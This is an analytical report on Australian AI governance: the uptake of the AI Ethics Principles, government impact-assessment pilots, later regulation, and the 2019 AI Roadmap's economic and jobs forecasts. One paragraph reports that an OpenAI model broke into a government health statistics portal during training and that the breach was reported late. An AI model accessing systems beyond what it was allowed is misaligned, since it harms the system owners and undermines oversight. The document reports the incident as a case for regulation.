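Participants reported that privacy and cyber security got the most attention in their organisations, and these were the areas under the heaviest government and public scrutiny. They knew what regulators expected and what would happen if they failed. On fairness and explainability, where the principles were often the main guide, they struggled to agree on what the words meant. Several said that privacy training was compulsory for all staff, while AI training was optional or only for technical teams. Legal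 pressure is the explanation their accounts best support, but it may not explain the whole difference, because privacy and security are also older fields with better-established methods.

CSIRO (2023) reported that in the Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian organisations, 82 per cent of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24 per cent had measures in place to ensure it. At least 58 per cent therefore believed they were acting responsibly without having such measures.

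CSIRO quoted these figures when it launched a guide by Gradient Institute on applying the eight principles, with advice on impact assessments, fairness measures and staff training. Respondents had asked for practical guidance in 2019, and companies still did not have enough of it in 2023.

Both figures in the Index are self-reported by businesses. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their safeguards, so the true share with working measures was more likely below 24 per cent than above it. The figures are good evidence that outsiders can learn very little from a company's confidence in its own ethics, but they don't show much about the effect of the principles, because there is no matching figure from before November 2019 and no comparison with businesses that had never read the principles. Some businesses with no measures may also have been using AI only for harmless tasks.

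Between February and April 2021, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers who built or used AI. Each received a summary of the principles beforehand and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. The interviewers then asked how each principle had come up, what the person had done about it and what tools would help.

Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency in 18 and privacy in 17. Fairness came up in ten, contestability in eight and human-centred values in three. This is partly because interviewees could choose only a few principles to discuss. Much of their work also concerned subjects such as genomes and autonomous machines, and didn't involve decisions like whether to approve someone's loan. Still, the principles that engineers mentioned most were the ones closest to ordinary good engineering, which they would probably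 have practised anyway.

The interviews on privacy show that people outside a project could stop it, and this constrained the researchers. The AI Ethics Principles gave nobody that power. Projects using sensitive data needed approval from a human research ethics committee. Some clients kept their data on their own servers, and some projects could not go ahead because the researchers could not get access. One participant said that data providers who did not trust the team would not collaborate, whether or not their concerns were correct.

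Removing personal details to protect privacy can also make a model less accurate. One interviewee called this trade-off "the real challenge", and the principles left it to the engineers to resolve.

The study's sample was limited. All the participants worked for one public research agency, whose digital arm had written the draft principles, and they had volunteered or been suggested by colleagues. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022) appears to draw on the same 21 interviews rather than a second sample.

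### From principles to a requirement for agencies

The federal government eventually imposed requirements on its own agencies that it would not impose on companies. In June 2024, the federal, state and territory governments agreed on the Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024), a common approach to checking their use of AI, based on the eight principles. A federal policy followed in September 2024. It required agencies to name officials accountable for AI and publish statements about their use of it, but let each agency decide how to check individual systems.

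The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology, then tested a draft impact assessment tool. Staff from 21 agencies volunteered to try it between September and November 2024. According to the agency's *Findings and recommendations*, the tool had 11 sections. In the first three, an official described the system's purpose and benefits and rated its main risks. If every risk was low, a senior executive could approve the project at that point. Otherwise the official went on to explain matters such as how the agency would define and measure fairness and how people could contest a decision.

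The agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 stopped after the third section, 14 went further, and the agencies did not say how far the other seven went. Only two systems were rated high risk. None of the 14 longer assessments reached the end or got through the legal review, which could take weeks or need outside lawyers. The pilot therefore mainly tested the part of the tool meant for harmless systems rather than the part meant for dangerous ones.

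Sixteen agencies returned 23 survey responses. About two-thirds said the tool had identified risks that their existing processes would have missed. Forty-one per cent, or about nine responses, said the assessment had led to changes in the project, while half said it had not. The respondents were volunteers, mostly assessing simple systems at an early stage. Even so, the survey provides some of the most direct evidence that the principles can change a project, in this case once an official had to answer written questions about them.

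Rating the risks caused the most trouble. Some officials did not know enough about AI to recognise the risks. Officials also had to rate each risk as it would be after their planned safeguards, so those who overestimated the safeguards could rate a serious risk as low and end the assessment early. Data61's 2019 risk matrix had a similar flaw. The DTA decided to base the ratings on the risk before safeguards instead.

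Participants in the pilot told the DTA that they wanted clear rules. They said the lack of requirements had made their agencies less willing to adopt AI, because they had no agreed way to show that a complex project was safe. Their experience contradicts the common claim that rules discourage innovation, though public servants may be more cautious than start-ups. Being voluntary also hurt the pilot, as some agencies put the assessments aside for more urgent work.

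The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) made impact assessments mandatory in an updated policy that took effect on 15 December 2025. The policy covers most federal departments and agencies but exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community (DTA, 2026). Government bodies with a separate corporate status, such as CSIRO, are only encouraged to follow it. The first new requirement began on 15 June 2026 and the rest take effect in December 2026.

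The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check every new use of AI against a list of criteria. If the use meets them, the agency must complete an impact assessment before deployment, enter the system in an internal register and monitor it afterwards. It must put a high-risk system under a board or senior executive, report it to the DTA and review it at least once a year. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to apply these rules to existing systems.

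The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) tells teams to assess these risks against the AI Ethics Principles. So the principles are still in force inside government, with more weight than they had in 2019, even though the department now describes them to business in the past tense. Enforcement remains internal, however. An agency rates its own systems and answers to its own executives and to the DTA, which advises but does not regulate. People affected by a system gain a channel for reporting safety concerns, but the assessment does not give them a court or tribunal to appeal to.

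### From principles to more guidance for business

Companies received new guidance several times before any new law. In September 2024 the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", or recommended safeguards. On the same day, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It offered three ways to impose them: adding them to existing laws as needed, passing a framework law to adapt those laws together, or passing a separate AI Act.

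The government did not carry out that proposal. On 21 October 2025 it published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduced the ten voluntary guardrails and the eight principles to six recommended practices. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia* says the practices are non-binding and give nobody a new right to sue. In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government said it would keep relying on existing laws. The Star's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported this as a retreat from the plans for high-risk AI. The plan did include some binding measures for particular harms, such as industry codes under online safety law.

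That position lasted about seven months. Information Age reported that in July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national AI standards, to be drafted by a new Office of AI, with a bill expected in early 2027. The first proposals, in a September consultation paper, covered large data centres and the training of the most capable AI models. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes the result as a series of separate duties, each with its own timetable.

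In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal during training. OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. It did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. The new rules, which still need legislation, would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly.

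The regulator resembles the AI Safety Commissioner that the Human Rights Commission wanted in 2021, but its announced duties are much narrower than the eight principles. The duties apply to companies such as OpenAI and mainly concern security. They would not help someone treated unfairly by a bank's lending model or an employer's screening software.

A change to privacy law comes closer to the principles and takes effect first. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect a person. Neely notes that the privacy regulator reads this broadly and that human review of the output does not exempt a decision. A regulator now interprets the word "significantly", which each company could interpret for itself under the principles. The duty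 is still weaker than the transparency principle in one respect, because a company can meet it with a paragraph in a privacy policy that few customers read. It also gives customers no new right to challenge the decision.

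## The AI Roadmap and its economic case

About a week after the AI Ethics Principles came out, Karen Andrews launched the AI Roadmap at Techtonic, a national summit of more than 100 academics and industry representatives in Canberra. The roadmap covered where Australia could profit from AI and what the country would need first.

The Australian government commissioned the roadmap in its 2018 budget. Its main title, *Artificial Intelligence*, is the same as that of the April discussion paper. Stefan Hajkowicz, a Data61 scientist who studies long-term trends, led its 12 authors. The roadmap was meant to advise the government and "help guide future investment in AI" (Hajkowicz, Karimi et al., 2019).

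Australia's productivity had grown over the previous ten years at about half its 30-year average rate. Hajkowicz and colleagues suggested that AI could restore productivity growth, comparing it to electricity because almost every industry can use it. But 14 advanced economies had already announced $86 billion of AI programs, far more than Australia could match, so the country had to choose where to compete.

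The AI Roadmap identified 285 existing uses of AI in Australia: 152 by companies, 93 by governments and 40 by research organisations. Data61 itself had put 2,400 sensors on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and its software used the readings to identify which parts needed maintenance first. The count shows that AI had spread widely, but not how many of the uses were worth their cost.

### Three strategies

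*Technological specialisation*, which means concentrating resources on a few fields, has the best evidence of the three strategies. Studies of European Union countries from 1969 to 1998 and of 20 OECD countries from 1975 to 1990 both linked specialisation to faster growth. Neither study showed which field a government should pick, and Hajkowicz and colleagues accepted that picking the wrong one was the main risk. Their example was Pittsburgh, which turned to steel research after most of its mills closed in the 1970s and 1980s. Pittsburgh illustrates the risk as well as the benefit, since its earlier specialisation in steel was the reason it needed to recover.

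*Mission-directed research* starts from a national problem and sets a target. Britain had chosen early diagnosis of chronic disease as a mission, and estimated that AI and other innovations could lead to 50,000 more early cancer diagnoses and 20,000 fewer deaths within five years of diagnosis. The roadmap suggests that Australia "might want to set a bold target" on cancer too, but doesn't propose one.

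*Business and knowledge ecosystems* are networks that link existing companies, agencies and universities, so the government does not have to build new institutions. The evidence for this approach is thin. It is mostly examples of companies, such as Apple and Commonwealth Bank, that organised themselves this way, and a company has control over its own divisions that nobody has over a country's universities and start-ups.

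The chapter ends with Watkins Steel, a Brisbane family firm that moved from steel fabrication into 3D scanning and design. It doubled in size without losing an employee. The roadmap presents this as a benefit of "AI enablement", but the equipment it describes is laser scanners, automated machinery and augmented-reality headsets, and it is unclear how much AI the firm used.

### Choosing the fields

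Hajkowicz and colleagues proposed three fields: health, ageing and disability; cities, towns and infrastructure; and natural resources and environment. Each had to be something Australia was already good at, address a serious problem at home, and produce results that other countries wanted to buy.

Natural resources easily passes the first test. Fortescue, a mining company, ran 112 driverless trucks in Western Australia and reported a 30 per cent productivity gain. Five global mining companies had licensed CSIRO's technology for automating underground coal mines. In farming, the Queensland University of Technology had built AgBot II, a solar-powered robot that finds and removes weeds. The roadmap cites the university's own estimate that AgBot II could save $1.3 billion a year.

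Australian agriculture had domestic problems too. The farm workforce had shrunk by 23,000 in a decade, and the median farmer was 56. Twenty-five weed species had become resistant to herbicides. Each year, 16.9 of every 100,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing died on the job, about eight times the national average.

The case weakens on the export test. Hajkowicz and colleagues cited rising world demand for food and the $90 billion revenue of Australia's mining equipment and services industry, but that figure covers the whole industry, not just its AI products. *Digital Innovation* (2018), a report by the consultancy AlphaBeta that the roadmap cites elsewhere, gave a closer estimate, putting the Asia-Pacific market for digital agriculture at $10 billion to $25 billion a year by 2028.

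AlphaBeta also described a case in which strength at home did not lead to exports. Australia had pioneered self-driving vehicles for mines, and much of that technology would have suited ordinary cars, but other countries built the products and came to dominate the market. AlphaBeta attributed this to Australia keeping its inventions in a limited domestic setting instead of finding world markets for them. A field can pass all three tests and still fail commercially, because the export test measures whether foreign buyers exist, not whether Australian companies are pursuing them.

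The tests were also easy to pass. The roadmap names no field that failed them, and the three chosen fields together cover hospitals, aged care, construction, transport, energy, water, farming, mining, fishing and forestry. That is a very broad specialisation for a country that was supposed to concentrate its money. Hajkowicz and colleagues called the choice "an early and emerging analysis" and expected to refine it.

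### Seven foundations and the place of ethics

The roadmap lists seven areas in which government, industry and the community "should consider taking action":

1. *Specialist workers.* Train people to build AI systems, starting with better mathematics teaching in the early school years.
2. *Career transitions.* Help other workers retrain as their jobs change.
3. *Data.* Give developers better access to data and clear guidance on using private information.
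4. *Trust.* Hold AI to high standards of quality and transparency, so that people will adopt it.
5. *Research.* Raise spending on research and development, which stood at 1.9 per cent of GDP against an OECD average of 2.4 per cent.
6. *Infrastructure and cybersecurity.* Improve internet access, especially in remote areas, and protect systems from attack.
7. *Standards and ethics.* Agree on technical standards and make sure that AI is safe and ethical.

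Trust and ethics appear twice in the roadmap, mainly as conditions for selling AI. Hajkowicz and colleagues wrote that developers had a "significant trust hurdle" to clear before consumers would buy their products. They cited an American survey, conducted shortly after a fatal crash involving an Uber automated car, in which 64 per cent of millennials said they would not ride in a self-driving car, up from 49 per cent. They suggested that developers could earn trust through good manuals, scientific reviews, visible trials and a sound company record.

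This advice suits a company trying to win customers, but it does less for people who never chose the system, such as the Houston teachers whom a secret scoring program rated ineffective. The school district was the user, and giving it a better manual would not have helped the teachers. They needed a way to contest their ratings, and the trust chapter does not discuss contestability. For ethics, the roadmap refers readers to the April discussion paper, although the department had already replaced that paper's draft principles.

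### Where the dollar figures came from

Publicity for the Roadmap focused mainly on two estimates, that AI could be worth $22.17 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and that digital technologies including AI could be worth $315 billion to Australia by 2028.

The first came from PwC, a large accounting and consulting firm. In 2017 PwC forecast that AI would make global GDP 14 per cent higher in 2030, a gain of US$15.7 trillion, as Chainey (2017) reported for the World Economic Forum. Converting this rounded forecast into Australian dollars produced a number with four significant figures, which made the forecast look more precise than it was. The roadmap's foreword, by CSIRO's chief executive Larry Marshall, gives $13 trillion instead and cites no source.

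Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. PwC's later forecast for 2035 ranges from a gain of 15 percentage points to 1 per cent in a pessimistic scenario with less trust and cooperation, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035*.

The $315 billion figure came from the AlphaBeta report and is a total for the ten years to 2028. AlphaBeta estimated how much extra output Australia would produce in each of those years, discounted later amounts by 10 per cent a year because future money is worth less than money now, and added up the results. At that discount rate, the total is equivalent to about $51 billion a year for ten years. The roadmap dates the figure "by 2028" in some places and "over the period 2020 – 2030" in another. Neither wording explains what AlphaBeta calculated, and a reader could easily take "$315 billion by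 2028" for a yearly sum.

The estimate has three other limits. It covers all digital innovation, including ordinary software and internet services, and gives no separate figure for AI. It is a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract older business that the new technology displaces. It also assumes that Australia catches up with other advanced economies by 2028. AlphaBeta found Australia 34 per cent behind them in the value it got from digital technology, and calculated that closing the gap would be worth $315 billion. That figure is not evidence that the roadmap's strategies would close the gap.

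AI's share was probably much smaller. The roadmap also cites a McKinsey estimate that digital technologies could add $140 billion to $250 billion to Australia's GDP by 2025, with $30 billion to $60 billion of that, between a fifth and a quarter, coming from automation. The same share of AlphaBeta's total would be around $70 billion over the decade, but this is only a rough guide because automation and AI are different things.

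AlphaBeta was not an outside check on the roadmap either. Data61's chief executive wrote in the introduction to the consultancy's report that Data61 had commissioned it, and five of the roadmap's 12 authors worked for AlphaBeta. One of them was Andrew Charlton, an AlphaBeta director who had promoted the $315 billion report in CSIRO's news release for its launch, *Australia's $315bn opportunity* (2018). The roadmap's reference list includes the report twice, under different numbers, so readers could mistake it for two sources.

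### The workforce forecast

The roadmap's main original economic research was a forecast of AI jobs. The team examined over 4 million Australian job advertisements published since 2014 and classed 5,200 of them as closely related to AI. After combining these with other, unnamed datasets, it estimated that Australia had 6,600 AI specialists, up from 650 in 2014. It forecast that industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 by 2030.

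The workforce would have to grow by about 15 per cent a year to go from 6,600 workers in 2019 to 32,000 in 2030, and by about 34 per cent a year to reach 161,000. Both rates are well below the 59 per cent a year implied for 2014 to 2019. But a workforce of 650 can grow tenfold through a few thousand hires, so its growth rate is a poor guide to how fast a much larger one will grow.

Hajkowicz and colleagues attributed the fivefold range to uncertainty about scientific progress and about how quickly industry would adopt AI. That was reasonable in 2019, but the "Quick Facts" at the front of the roadmap omit the lower figure of 32,000 and give industry's need as "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers". The word "new" is also wrong, because the forecast was for the whole workforce, including the 6,600 already in it. Information Age opened its report with the same upper figure and gave the full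 range further down.

The roadmap's definition of the 6,600 specialists includes people working in data science, but a few paragraphs later the roadmap puts the number of data scientists in Australia at 301,000 in 2017. Both numbers can be right only if the first definition is very narrow or the second very loose. Any forecast based on these categories can change greatly when their definitions change.

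At the launch, Andrews promised that "AI will mean more jobs, not less", as quoted in iTnews' *Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea*. The forecast of how many specialists industry would need can't support that promise, because it leaves out the jobs that AI might replace. For the net effect on jobs, the roadmap relied on a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide and create 133 million by 2022.

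### "Late and under-resourced"

Clare O'Neil, the opposition Labor Party's innovation spokesperson, attacked the government for acting late and spending little. She compared its $29.9 million over four years with the more than $30 billion China was seeking to invest and $2.4 billion over five years in France, Riley reported in *AI roadmap points to co-creation*.

The comparison with China shows little, because it mixes a plan with a budget and the two countries differ so much in size. France is a fairer comparison. It committed about 64 times as much per year as Australia, with less than three times the population. O'Neil's figure left out other public money, such as the $243 million in research grants that the Australian Research Council had awarded since 2010 for AI and image processing, but including it would not close the gap.

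Marshall conceded in the same article that Australia was late. He argued that the country could not compete if it tried to "boil the ocean", so it should put more effort into fewer, bigger projects. He pointed to $19 million that CSIRO was investing in the roadmap's three fields. According to CSIRO (2019), it had already announced this money in November 2018, a year before the launch. The original list of target areas also included regional security, which is not one of the three fields, and did not include cities.

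Other critics doubted that Australia had the strengths the plan relied on. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI professor at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that the country was "punching well below its weight" and was among the worst in the OECD at turning research into products, Information Age reported. The magazine also cited a Deloitte survey in which only 22 per cent of Australian companies wanted to use AI to get or stay ahead of competitors, compared with 55 per cent in China.

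Focus would have been a stronger answer if the roadmap had proposed a budget for it. The roadmap sets no budget for any field, strategy or foundation. It has no deadlines either. A diagram shows four stages on the way to 2030, from experiments to new industries, but doesn't date them. The roadmap also makes no body responsible for the work. The closest it comes is suggesting that the government "could consider leading the coordination" of a specialisation strategy. Advisers cannot commit a government's money, but they could have proposed costs and targets for ministers to accept or reject.

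### What followed

In 2021, the industry minister launched Australia's first AI Action Plan as part of a $124 million commitment in that year's budget, about four times the 2018 sum. In the launch speech, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the minister traced the plan to consultation that began at the Techtonic summit. The roadmap and its launch therefore helped start the process, though the plan took about another 18 months.

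The 2021 funding also created the National AI Centre, a permanent body to promote the adoption of AI. CSIRO ran it at first, and it now sits in the industry department. Hajkowicz was joint lead author of the centre's survey of the industry, *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz et al., 2025). Skills remain a concern. In August 2026 the centre helped run the first National AI Skills Forum, where more than 250 leaders discussed how to build workforce skills fast enough (Goswami, *'AI capability is a team sport'*, 2026). Training is also one of the actions in the 2025 National AI Plan.

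The closest check on the workforce forecast is *Meeting the AI Skills Boom* (2024), by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. It estimated that 27,000 people in technology occupations worked on AI in 2023. Steady growth towards the roadmap's upper figure would have produced about 21,000 by then, so on this estimate Australia was ahead of the fastest path. The workforce would then need to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year to pass 32,000 by 2030, but by 29 per cent a year to reach 161,000.

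The Tech Council estimated the 27,000 workers rather than counting them. It started from the roadmap's 6,600 and extended that number using the trend in the share of Australian LinkedIn users who had AI skills or worked in AI occupations, so any error in the 6,600 carries over to the 27,000. People can also add a skill to a profile without changing jobs, and many had reason to do so after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

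The Tech Council also published a larger forecast of 200,000 AI workers by 2030. It adds 39,000 people in supporting jobs, such as sales, law and human resources, to the roadmap's upper figure of 161,000. Reusing that figure five years later adds no new evidence for it. The wider definition gives 33,600 AI workers in 2023, which isn't directly comparable with the roadmap's lower figure of 32,000 because the roadmap counted only specialists.

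Job advertisements, which the roadmap also used as data, show a less even rise. PwC's *Two futures for Australian jobs in an AI era* (2026) found that advertisements asking for AI skills doubled between 2024 and 2025 after four years of limited growth, and that hiring of AI specialists rose by more than 80 per cent in 2025. The recent surge makes the lower end of the forecast look too low. The limited growth before it is hard to reconcile with the Tech Council's estimate, which implies that the specialist workforce grew by about 42 per cent a year between 2019 and 2023.
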